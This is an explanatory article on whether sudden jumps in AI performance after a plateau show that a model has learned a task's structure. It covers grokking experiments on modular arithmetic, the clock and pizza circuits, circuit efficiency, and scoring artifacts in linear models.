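# Do sudden jumps in AI performance after a plateau show that a system has learned the structure of a task?

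## What a sudden jump after a plateau is

An AI system sometimes makes no visible progress on a task for a long time and then improves abruptly. The flat stretch is a plateau, whether it covers much of one training run or several successive models. A jump is a rise in the score that is short compared with the plateau before it. Researchers disagree about whether a jump shows that the system relied on stored answers at first and then learned the structure of the task. The inference is appealing because the pattern resembles the moment when a person sees how a puzzle works. Much of the disagreement goes back to an experiment with a small network and a table of arithmetic.

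### The experiment with arithmetic modulo 97

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks at OpenAI to complete tables of arithmetic operations. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and each training step changes the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. The team's best-known run used division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96, as on a clock face. In this arithmetic, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because twice 50 is 100, which is 3 more than 97 and so counts as 3.

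There are 97 numbers to divide and 96 to divide by, since zero is excluded, which makes 9,312 equations. The network received half of them, with the answers. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it didn't show that 50 follows 49. The network was a transformer, as today's language models are, but a tiny one, with two layers and roughly 400,000 weights.

The model got nearly all the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, its accuracy stayed close to the 1% expected from guessing among 97 possible answers, and it improved very little until about step 100,000. Accuracy on these unseen equations became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000.

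According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team discovered the effect by accident when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. Practitioners normally stop once the error on unseen data starts to climb, and this run had gone far past that point. Further experiments showed how much the effect depends on circumstances. The less data a network received, the more training it needed before it got unseen equations right. On another operation, the team trained many copies from different random starting weights, all for the same number of steps, and stopped when about half had succeeded on unseen cases. On one operation, the networks learned the training equations but never improved on unseen ones, so a long plateau does not always end in a jump.

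The delay before the rise is clear in these experiments, but how sudden the rise looks depends partly on the graph's scale. Power and colleagues plotted steps on a logarithmic axis, which gives the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 the same width as the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000. Counted in steps, the climb from the first signs of success to near-perfect accuracy may have taken several times as long as the plateau. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, plot their example on an ordinary axis, and the rise (from about epoch 4,000 to epoch 8,000, an epoch being one pass through the training data) is again longer than the flat part (from 1,000 to 4,000).

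Even the size of the delay depends on how it is measured. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, divides the time at which accuracy on unseen data passes a threshold by the time at which accuracy on the training data passes it. For the division run, that ratio is about 1,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) instead uses the difference in epochs, with thresholds of 99% for training data and 98% for unseen data. Zhao notes that moving a threshold from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay.

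### What the curves measure

The equations the network trained on are the training data. The rest of the table is held-out data, which the researchers kept out of training to test whether learning carries over. The table was split at random, so the held-out equations are of the same kind as the training equations. If the network fails on them, it is because what it learned did not extend beyond the equations it trained on.

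A lookup table with 4,656 entries would answer every training equation correctly and none of the others. Storing answers like this, without a rule that covers new cases, is memorisation. Generalisation is correct performance on examples that were not in the training data. One network can do both. Power and colleagues corrupted part of the training data for one operation by giving some equations the answers to others. Every network still reached 100% accuracy on its training data, including the wrong answers, and corrupting up to 1,000 equations reduced generalisation only a little. Those networks must have held something like a rule together with a list of exceptions, so high held-out accuracy does not show that memorisation has stopped.

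Accuracy is the share of answers that count as correct. Training instead reduces the loss, a continuous measure of error. For tasks like this one, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over the examples. A network's outputs can change while its accuracy stays flat. Zhao gives the example of a network whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while some wrong answer stays slightly more probable. The loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.8, and accuracy remains at zero. In some of the 2022 runs, the loss on held-out data first rose and later fell, although accuracy on the same data showed no such reversal.

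This is one form of the distinction between performance, which is the observed score, and competence, which is the underlying ability the score is meant to measure. At step 50,000 of the division run, the network scored poorly on held-out equations. It could have learned nothing useful, or it could have been most of the way to a general method. By the end of the run, inferring competence from the score is much safer, because the held-out half contains every remaining case of division modulo 97. That inference applies only to division modulo 97, so we can't tell from the score how the same network would do on division modulo 101.

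Many experiments of this type add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the form that Bertolotti and Cazzola give, training minimises

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the training data, $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\lVert \theta \rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network fits its training data, $L$ is close to zero and gives the weights little reason to change. The penalty still does, and it favours solutions with small weights, which may be the more general ones. Popular accounts often present this as the cause of the late improvement. But the famous division run used no weight decay at all, although most of the team's other runs did, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the same delay arises without it. Weight decay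 can help generalisation along, then, but it is not a necessary ingredient.

The last term, circuit, means a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Zhao adds that a claim about a circuit should predict what happens to the output when someone removes the part or replaces its values. One circuit might retrieve a stored answer to an equation while another computes it, and both give the same result on a training equation. Researchers who took networks like these apart found circuits that compute the answer by a kind of trigonometry, but they could not have learned this from the accuracy curve. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* therefore treats fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high accuracy on new data as three separate events. The gaps between these events can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

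### Three horizontal axes

The 2022 graph has training steps on its horizontal axis, and every point shows the same network at a different stage of training. Many of the jumps people cite in discussions of AI come from another kind of graph.

One kind of jump appears when performance is plotted against the size of the model or the amount of computation used to train it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of abilities that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters (weights), which did clearly better than chance. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise on the same test came at 68 billion parameters, so size alone does not determine where the jump occurs.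 Each point in such a graph is a separate model, so the jump is a difference between models rather than a change in one model during training.

Chance also affects whether performance appears to jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. Some seeds produced a smooth trend across model sizes and others an abrupt one. The researchers argue that on certain tasks a model ends up either good or bad, with little in between, and that the odds of ending up good change continuously with size. A graph with one model per size can make that gradual change in the odds look like a sudden jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) avoids this confusion by separating the effects of model size and training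 time. It uses ten seeds at each size of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and looks within each run for the first training step at which the correct answer becomes the model's top choice.

The remaining kind of graph has the date of release on the horizontal axis. A case in the collection by Wei and colleagues comes close to it. In 2020, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a benchmark of how well a system handles word meaning, when given one worked example in the prompt (the one-shot setting). GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. In 2022 Google's PaLM, which has the same general architecture and 540 billion parameters, scored well above chance. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM did much worse, which points to scale as the cause. Comparisons between releases often lack such a control.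 The makers may have changed the data, the training method, the prompt and the tools around the model together, and a jump in the score does not show which of these changes mattered.

A jump shows one system changing only when performance is plotted against training steps. An argument that uses the division experiment to draw conclusions about a new commercial model switches from one axis to another, so it needs a separate reason to think the same thing happens on both.

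### Four readings of a jump

On the structure reading, a jump comes when the system has found the relations that generate the right answers. In the division run, it would have found a method of dividing that works for any pair in the table.

The scoring explanation is that the underlying ability grew steadily, and the jump appears because the measure gives no credit until an answer is entirely right or the correct option ranks above the others.

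According to the memorisation reading, the training data contained the test questions or close variants of them, and the system gets its new score by reproducing what it stored.

On the strategy reading, something inside the system changed: it switched from one way of producing answers to another. The new way may follow the structure of the task, but it could equally be a better shortcut, which relies on a cue that happens to give right answers on the data at hand.

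These readings can be true together. Zhao writes that a new internal mechanism and a scoring effect are "not mutually exclusive". A model may learn several prerequisites gradually and then combine them into a new circuit, while the benchmark is scored only as pass or fail. Memorisation can also play a part if the system relied on stored answers before the jump or still uses them for some of the test. It is usually useful to ask how much of a given jump each reading explains.

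### The word "grokking"

Power and colleagues named their effect grokking, and the name favours one of the four readings. The verb comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it is a Martian word that literally means "to drink" and stands for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed. Programmers have long used it to mean knowing a system intimately. The 2022 experiment measured a rise in held-out accuracy long after training accuracy had risen. Zhao defines grokking by the timing of the curves, as do Bertolotti and Cazzola, so a run can satisfy either definition before anyone has examined what the network does.

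People still tend to use "grok" in its everyday sense of understanding something deeply. Quanta Magazine reported that the network "had grokked and become the solution". The article also describes the work of researchers who examined the inner workings of such networks, and it quotes a warning from Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do.

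The label "grokking" guarantees little about what a system has learned. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, later found the same delayed generalisation in Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, and in linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of its inputs and which few people would say understands its data.

The other result comes from *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, in which He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that chain two facts together, such as the birth year of somebody's wife. The intended route is to work out who the wife is and then look up her birth year. With one mixture of training data, the accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the correct answers did not seem to depend on identifying the person in the middle. The researchers judged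 this by decoding the network's intermediate layers, which could have missed something. A follow-up test gave stronger evidence. When the team taught these networks new facts, the networks stored them but failed to chain them with old ones. Networks that did identify the person in the middle could often chain new facts with old ones, at least when the new fact came first. The team calls the failing networks "fake grokked", which uses "grokked" to mean more than the accuracy curve that defines it.

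## The view that a jump marks the discovery of the task's structure

The best evidence for this view comes from a small network whose method researchers can write as a formula. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained transformers to add whole numbers modulo 113, waited for the late rise in held-out accuracy, and then worked out from the weights how the network added. They found that it places numbers on a circle and adds by rotating around it. Modular arithmetic has this circular structure, like the hours on a clock face. This kind of analysis is called mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

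The main network had one layer, while the one in the division experiment had two. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 entries in the table for addition modulo 113, or about 3,830 sums with their answers. Each number was again represented by an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that the numbers could be arranged in a circle. Training used weight decay and ran for 40,000 epochs. The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the rest of the table stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

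### Addition as rotation

The method is easier to follow with 7 numbers than with 113. The numbers 0 to 6 are placed at equal distances around a circle, so each step is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. This is the right answer, because 5 + 4 = 9, and dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

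The network has no direct access to angles. It holds each number as the two coordinates of its point on the circle, which are the cosine and the sine of the angle. To get the coordinates of the summed angle, it multiplies and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

The attention part of the transformer and a layer of 512 units (neurons) behind it carry out this step. The last step compares the result with every possible answer $c$ by turning back through the angle of $c$. If $c$ is right, the turn ends exactly at zero degrees, where the cosine has its highest value, 1. A wrong candidate ends somewhere else and gets less. The network does this on several circles at once and adds up the results, so the score of a candidate is

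$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $p$ is the modulus and each $k$ is a frequency, the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds around the circle before it returns to the start. With $k=1$ and $p=7$, neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart, and with $k=2$ they are 102.9 degrees apart. Researchers call such a score a logit, and the network converts the logits into probabilities.

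The need for several circles becomes clear when one calculates the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

On the first circle alone, the right answer wins, but 1 and 3 come fairly close. On the second circle the closest rivals are 5 and 6, and on the third they are 0 and 4. Because each circle has different near misses, they cancel in the sum, and every wrong answer ends up at exactly −0.5. (Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would add nothing new, because they give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1.)

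For modulus 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the main network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues explain why one frequency would not be enough. On frequency 14, a candidate eight places away from the right answer scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. On frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. A candidate sixteen places away scores high on both frequencies but only −0.65 on frequency 52. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the candidate eight places away about 1.4, a wide enough gap to pick the right answer.

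### Evidence that the network works this way

For each of the 12,769 sums, the network scores 113 candidate answers, and a weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variance in these scores. That fit alone would be weak evidence, because a formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them. But inside the network, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency also explains over 85% of the neuron's variance.

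The stronger evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a computation and measuring the effect. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs, the loss rose considerably. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once cut the loss by 70%, as if they had been noise. On this account, the neurons' activity reaches the outputs through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers blocked those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

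Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, each with three or four frequencies, which differed from network to network. Two-layer transformers and networks trained with modulus 53 or 109 also used this method. The formula fits less well when weight decay is replaced with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. In the worst case it explains only about 71% of the variance in the scores, and the dropout networks were also slightly less accurate.

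### Three phases behind one jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies mattered at the end of training, they could look for them earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. The restricted loss is calculated from only the key frequencies' contribution to the outputs. It falls as the rotation circuit gets better at the task, even if memorised answers still interfere with the full output. The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and measures how well the remainder does on the training data. Memorised answers should not be concentrated in a few frequencies, so the removal should barely affect them. The excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on rotation.

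With these measures the run splits into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The training loss and the excluded loss both fall, while the restricted loss stays high. The network is storing answers and makes no use of the frequencies it will later depend on.
- **Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400.** The training loss and the held-out loss are both flat, so on the usual graph nothing happens. But the excluded loss rises, the restricted loss begins to fall, and the weights shrink.
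- **Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000.** The weights shrink faster, the stored answers disappear, and the held-out loss drops suddenly.

The visible jump therefore happened during cleanup, after the rotation circuit had been growing for about 8,000 epochs. The structure reading is right that the network computes its answers from the structure of the task by the end of the jump, but the network had been learning that structure well before then. Accuracy jumped when stored answers stopped masking a circuit that was mostly in place. During training, a version of the network with everything except the key frequencies removed was more accurate than the full network.

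*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a run with the same order of events. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By step 1,500 the general circuit contributed more to the right answer than memorisation, but the held-out loss only started to fall at step 3,500. The researchers warn that their method of separating the two contributions tends to overstate the general circuit's, so the true gap may have been shorter.

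These measures require the finished network, because the researcher must know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest, but this still requires knowing that the network will use frequencies to solve the task. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. A later section covers kinds of hidden progress that are less tied to one task.

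A network can learn the structure of a task without a delayed jump. The team varied the share of the addition table used for training. With 60% or more, the network generalised without a plateau and still ended up adding by rotation. The familiar delay appeared with 30% to 50%. With 10% or 20%, the network had not generalised when training stopped at 40,000 epochs.

### Why the general circuit displaces the stored answers

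The network already fits its training data by epoch 1,400. Weight decay keeps changing the weights after that, but this alone does not explain why the changes favour the rotation circuit. Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain it with an idea they call circuit efficiency.

Even after a network gets every training answer right, it can reduce its loss slightly by giving those answers higher scores, which makes it more confident. Higher scores normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so training settles where the two pressures balance. Suppose the network contains two circuits that are both right on all the training data, one that looks answers up and one that computes them. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces higher scores from the same total size of weights. The network can lower its overall loss, which includes the weight penalty, by strengthening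 that circuit and weakening the other, without changing any of its answers on the training data.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A lookup table has to grow with every new example, so it needs larger weights to reach a given level of confidence. A circuit that adds by rotation handles a new sum without any change. Memorising needs smaller weights than the rotation circuit when there are only a handful of examples, but larger ones once the dataset passes a certain size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Weight decay should favour the general circuit well above that size and the stored answers well below it.

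This explains why the general circuit eventually dominates, but explaining the delay requires one more assumption, that the general circuit is slower to learn. To check that these assumptions are enough, the researchers built a toy model with two fixed tables of answers, one right everywhere and one right only on the training data. Training could adjust only how strongly each table contributed. When the table that was right everywhere needed smaller weights than the other but was slower to learn, the held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed larger weights, the held-out loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the held-out loss fell together with the training loss. The toy model shows that the explanation is consistent, and the researchers treat it as showing no more than that. They list why general circuits develop more slowly in real networks as an unsolved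 question.

They then measured efficiency in real transformers doing addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise. To get networks that mostly used rotation, they trained others on large parts of the table and kept those in which rotation produced over 95% of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to get the same score, but the networks using rotation did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than some of those using rotation.

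### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The account gets most of its credibility from two effects that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had reported before they predicted them.

If data size decides which circuit is more efficient, then a network that has already generalised should stop doing so if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table until accuracy was 100%, then continued on a small part of it. Accuracy on the rest fell sharply, to almost zero for the smallest sets, while accuracy on the remaining training examples stayed perfect. Networks often forget old skills when they learn new material, but these networks were trained only on examples from the original table, all of which fit the rule for addition.

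The remaining accuracy changed sharply within a narrow range of dataset sizes, as one would expect near a crossing point, and hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. The theory requires this second result, because the penalty applies to both circuits alike and strengthening it does not change which one it penalizes less. The team also found ungrokking on many other arithmetic and symbolic tasks, and on most of them the turning point again did not depend on the penalty's strength.

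The other effect, semi-grokking, is a late rise in held-out accuracy that stops partway. Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so the network might keep a mixture of both. This is a weaker prediction because the theory also allowed for the network to keep only one. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end. In one example, accuracy rose late and settled at 83%. Many other runs paused at a middling level before they generalised fully. In one run chosen for closer study, accuracy climbed to about 55% around epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that this last rise happened because the network developed a more efficient version of the general circuit, but they have not confirmed it.

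The critical size can vary for the same task, depending on the network's starting point. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 sums, while networks that had first learned the whole table kept that level with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

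A result from the earlier work also doesn't fit the efficiency account well. With modulus 53, Nanda and colleagues found that networks never generalised at their usual weight decay but did when it was five times stronger. They suggested that such a small table is easy to memorise, so stronger weight decay is needed to remove the stored answers. But if the efficiency account is right, the strength of weight decay should affect how long the change takes, not whether it happens. The networks with weaker weight decay may have just needed more epochs, and a much longer run would distinguish this explanation from theirs.

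Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in the division run. Nanda and colleagues, however, never saw grokking in their own networks without some form of regularisation (any device in training that discourages needlessly complicated solutions). Varma and colleagues speculate that ordinary training already mildly favours efficient circuits and that weight decay strengthens this effect, which would explain why grokking is slower and harder to produce without weight decay. They also point out that the sharpness of the jump depends on there being two groups of circuits with nothing in between. A language model uses many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency, so it may not show a single clean switch.

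### Complexity at the transition

If a network replaces a list of answers with a rule, it should become simpler. For example, each answer in addition modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits to write down, so a list of 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits, while the rule fits in one line of a computer program.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this simplification directly. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Nobody can compute that length in general, but any compressed file puts an upper limit on it, so a network that compresses to a small file must be simple. Compressing the raw weights doesn't work well, because they are mostly random noise left over from the start of training. They therefore look for a coarser version of the weights that changes the training loss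 by less than a set tolerance, and compress that. JPEG compression similarly drops detail that the eye won't miss. The resulting limits are 30 to 40 times tighter than those from simple compression.

In suitably regularised networks, complexity rose during memorisation, then fell as held-out accuracy improved. Complexity also rose in networks without regularisation, but it stayed high and those networks never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at every tolerance the team tried. Unlike the restricted and excluded losses, this measure can be used without knowing the algorithm beforehand.

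DeMoss and colleagues trained their networks in a way that favoured simplicity, partly with a method they designed for that purpose, so some fall in compressed file size was to be expected. The timing of the fall is more informative about whether the networks learned the task's structure, because it coincided with generalisation. But compressed file size does not show which rule a network follows, since a simple but wrong rule would compress just as well. The evidence that the rule is addition on a circle still comes from the ablations.

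### Clocks and pizzas

A task like modular addition may have more than one structure for a network to find. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks trained on the same addition table can learn different algorithms. They used modulus 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention was held constant. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The standard network then added angles as described above (the "clock" algorithm), while the modified network used a different method (the "pizza" algorithm).

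The pizza algorithm starts with the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. In the example with 7 numbers, 5 and 4 sit at 257.1 and 205.7 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives the sum of the two angles and hence the answer. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. This method uses absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily, while the clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do. This fits the finding that the network without working attention used the pizza algorithm.

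The weakness of the pizza algorithm is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. This weakness is visible in the scores. A clock scores a candidate by $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, and a pizza multiplies the same expression by

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|,$$

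which gets smaller as the two numbers approach opposite sides. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k=1$, the factor is 0.90 and makes little difference. For 5 + 2 it is 0.22, and the lead of the right answer over its nearest rivals shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08. Other frequencies make up for this, because numbers that lie nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. For 5 + 2 the factor is 0.90 at $k=2$ and 0.62 at $k=3$.

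Zhong and colleagues used this signature to tell the networks apart. When they restricted the modified network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, that network got 32.8% of all sums right, and its errors clustered at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the clock network got 100% right with its three circles. As the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the networks, the algorithm they usually learned changed abruptly. Some networks used neither method and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

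This counts against the strong form of the structure reading, which holds that there is a single right method and that the jump shows the network has found it. A rise in held-out accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. With the pizza algorithm, the network's confidence also depends on the difference between the two numbers. That difference is irrelevant to their sum, and the dependence comes from the operations the network had available. A weaker form of the reading survives, because both algorithms use the fact that the numbers form a circle, and both compute the answer from the inputs instead of looking it up in a list of stored sums. A later section discusses whether this is enough to count as understanding.

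*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single algorithm, because both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, several numbers from 0 to 34 leave 2 when divided by 5, and several leave 3 when divided by 7, but only 17 does both.

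In a network, a group of neurons that share a frequency works like one remainder. With modulus 59 and frequency 15, the wave repeats every 59/15 places, or about 3.9. A neuron that responds strongly to one number therefore also responds strongly to the numbers four places away on either side, so the group narrows the answer down to roughly every fourth number. The match is only approximate because 59 is prime, so steps of four don't divide the circle evenly. Another group with a different frequency picks out a different set, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The cosine formula from the start of this section, which has modulus 113, works the same way. Frequency 14 hardly separates candidates eight places apart because its wave repeats every 113/14 places, or about 8.1, but frequency 35 rules out the wrong candidate.

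To test the idea on pizzas, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reanalyses a pizza transformer from earlier work. Its neurons showed the same spacing, and after a suitable reordering of the inputs they looked almost identical to the simple neurons of other networks. The same was true of a clock transformer. This is decent evidence for a shared plan, but the plan is general because it leaves out how each network combines its two inputs, which is where clocks and pizzas differ. The broader idea that networks trained on the same task converge on the same internal solutions is called universality, and Barez and colleagues still listed it among the field's hypotheses in 2026.

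## The view that the jump comes from the way performance is scored

A network that adds by rotation has learned something that its accuracy curve doesn't show. An accuracy curve can also mislead by jumping when nothing in the model has changed abruptly. On this view, the jump comes from the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. The clearest example is a model so simple that a formula describes its whole course of training.

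### A linear model that groks

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a model that multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. They used two such models. The teacher has fixed weights and supplies the right answers. The student starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce its squared error on the teacher's examples. Each input is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), with 1,000 numbers in the main experiments. The student can't store a list of answers separately from a rule, because it has a single set of weights and uses all of them for every input.

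The output is a number on a continuous scale, so it practically never matches the teacher's answer exactly. Levi and colleagues therefore count an answer as correct when its squared error is below a threshold $\epsilon$. On new inputs, the student's errors follow a normal distribution around zero, and the variance of that distribution is the held-out loss $L$. Accuracy is the share of errors that land within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of zero:

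$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2L}}\right),$$

where erf, the error function, converts a distance from the mean into the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls within it.

| Held-out loss $L$ | Distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $100\epsilon$ | 0.1 | 8% |
| $10\epsilon$ | 0.32 | 25% |
| $\epsilon$ | 1 | 68% |
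| $\epsilon/4$ | 2 | 95% |

In the main experiments $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the loss starts at about 1, or $1{,}000\epsilon$, which gives an accuracy of 2.5%. Cutting the loss by 90% raises accuracy by only five or six points. Cutting the remaining loss by 90% adds 17 points, and a third 90% cut adds 43. If the loss keeps shrinking by the same percentage per step, accuracy hardly changes at first, then climbs steeply and levels off near 100%. Levi and colleagues point out that nothing of interest happens to the model when its loss passes the threshold.

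This accounts for the steep climb, but grokking also requires held-out accuracy to lag behind training accuracy. In the linear model, the lag comes from the limited training sample. Some combinations of the input numbers vary a lot within the sample and others hardly vary. The student quickly corrects its weights for the combinations that vary a lot. It corrects the others slowly, and their remaining error adds little to the training loss. In new inputs, all the combinations vary equally, so the same error counts in full toward the held-out loss.

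Suppose the training inputs have variance $\nu$ in one direction. The student's squared error in that direction shrinks as $e^{-4\eta\nu t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and $t$ is the number of steps. Averaging over all directions gives

$$L_{\text{train}} \approx \text{average of } \nu e^{-4\eta\nu t}, \qquad L_{\text{held-out}} \approx \text{average of } e^{-4\eta\nu t}.$$

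The smallest $\nu$ depends on $\lambda$, which here means the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and not the strength of weight decay as it did earlier. For $\lambda$ below 1, the smallest $\nu$ is $(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$. Late in training only the slowest directions still matter, so both losses fall at the rate $4\eta(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$, and the held-out loss is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$. The delay is the time it takes to make up that factor, which is the factor's logarithm divided by the rate:

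$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\lambda}}\right)}{2\eta(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the formula gives a delay of about 139 steps at $\lambda = 0.25$ (4,000 examples for 1,000 dimensions) and about 11,500 steps at $\lambda = 0.81$ (about 1,235 examples). The formula holds only for very small thresholds. Solving the loss equations numerically for $\epsilon = 0.001$ gives roughly 85 and 5,500 steps. In the slower case, training accuracy reaches 95% near step 1,840, when held-out accuracy is about 24%. Held-out loss has already fallen by about 99% at that point, but held-out accuracy doesn't reach 95% until near step 7,300.

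In the linear model, as in the division experiment, the delay grows as the number of examples shrinks. With fewer examples than dimensions, the training inputs don't vary in some directions, and without weight decay the held-out loss never falls below $1 - 1/\lambda$. Varma and colleagues explained their critical dataset size by competition between two circuits. The linear model also has a critical size but has no circuits that could compete, so the existence of such a size is weak evidence for their account, though their prediction of ungrokking is stronger evidence.

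Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of how they define accuracy. Their definition does explain why accuracy climbs so steeply, but the lag between the training and test losses would exist even without an accuracy threshold. The formulas also matched small two-layer networks, including some with a nonlinear step between the layers, though the team calls this evidence preliminary. They add that accuracy depends directly on the loss only because of how the model is set up.

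### A proof without a threshold

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, measure success by the squared loss, which involves no threshold. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, in models with more weights than training examples. They prove that, with enough data and enough weights, the training loss becomes small early with high probability, while the held-out loss stays high until long afterwards and then becomes small too. Weakening the weight decay can make this delay arbitrarily long.

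In the simplest case, the teacher's answer is always zero. The student starts with random weights, so its first answers are wrong, but training soon brings its answers on the training examples close to zero. When the student has more weights than training examples, some combinations of weights have no effect on any training answer. Only weight decay changes these combinations, multiplying them by $1-\eta\gamma$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, they take about 69,000 steps to halve, so the student generalises late.

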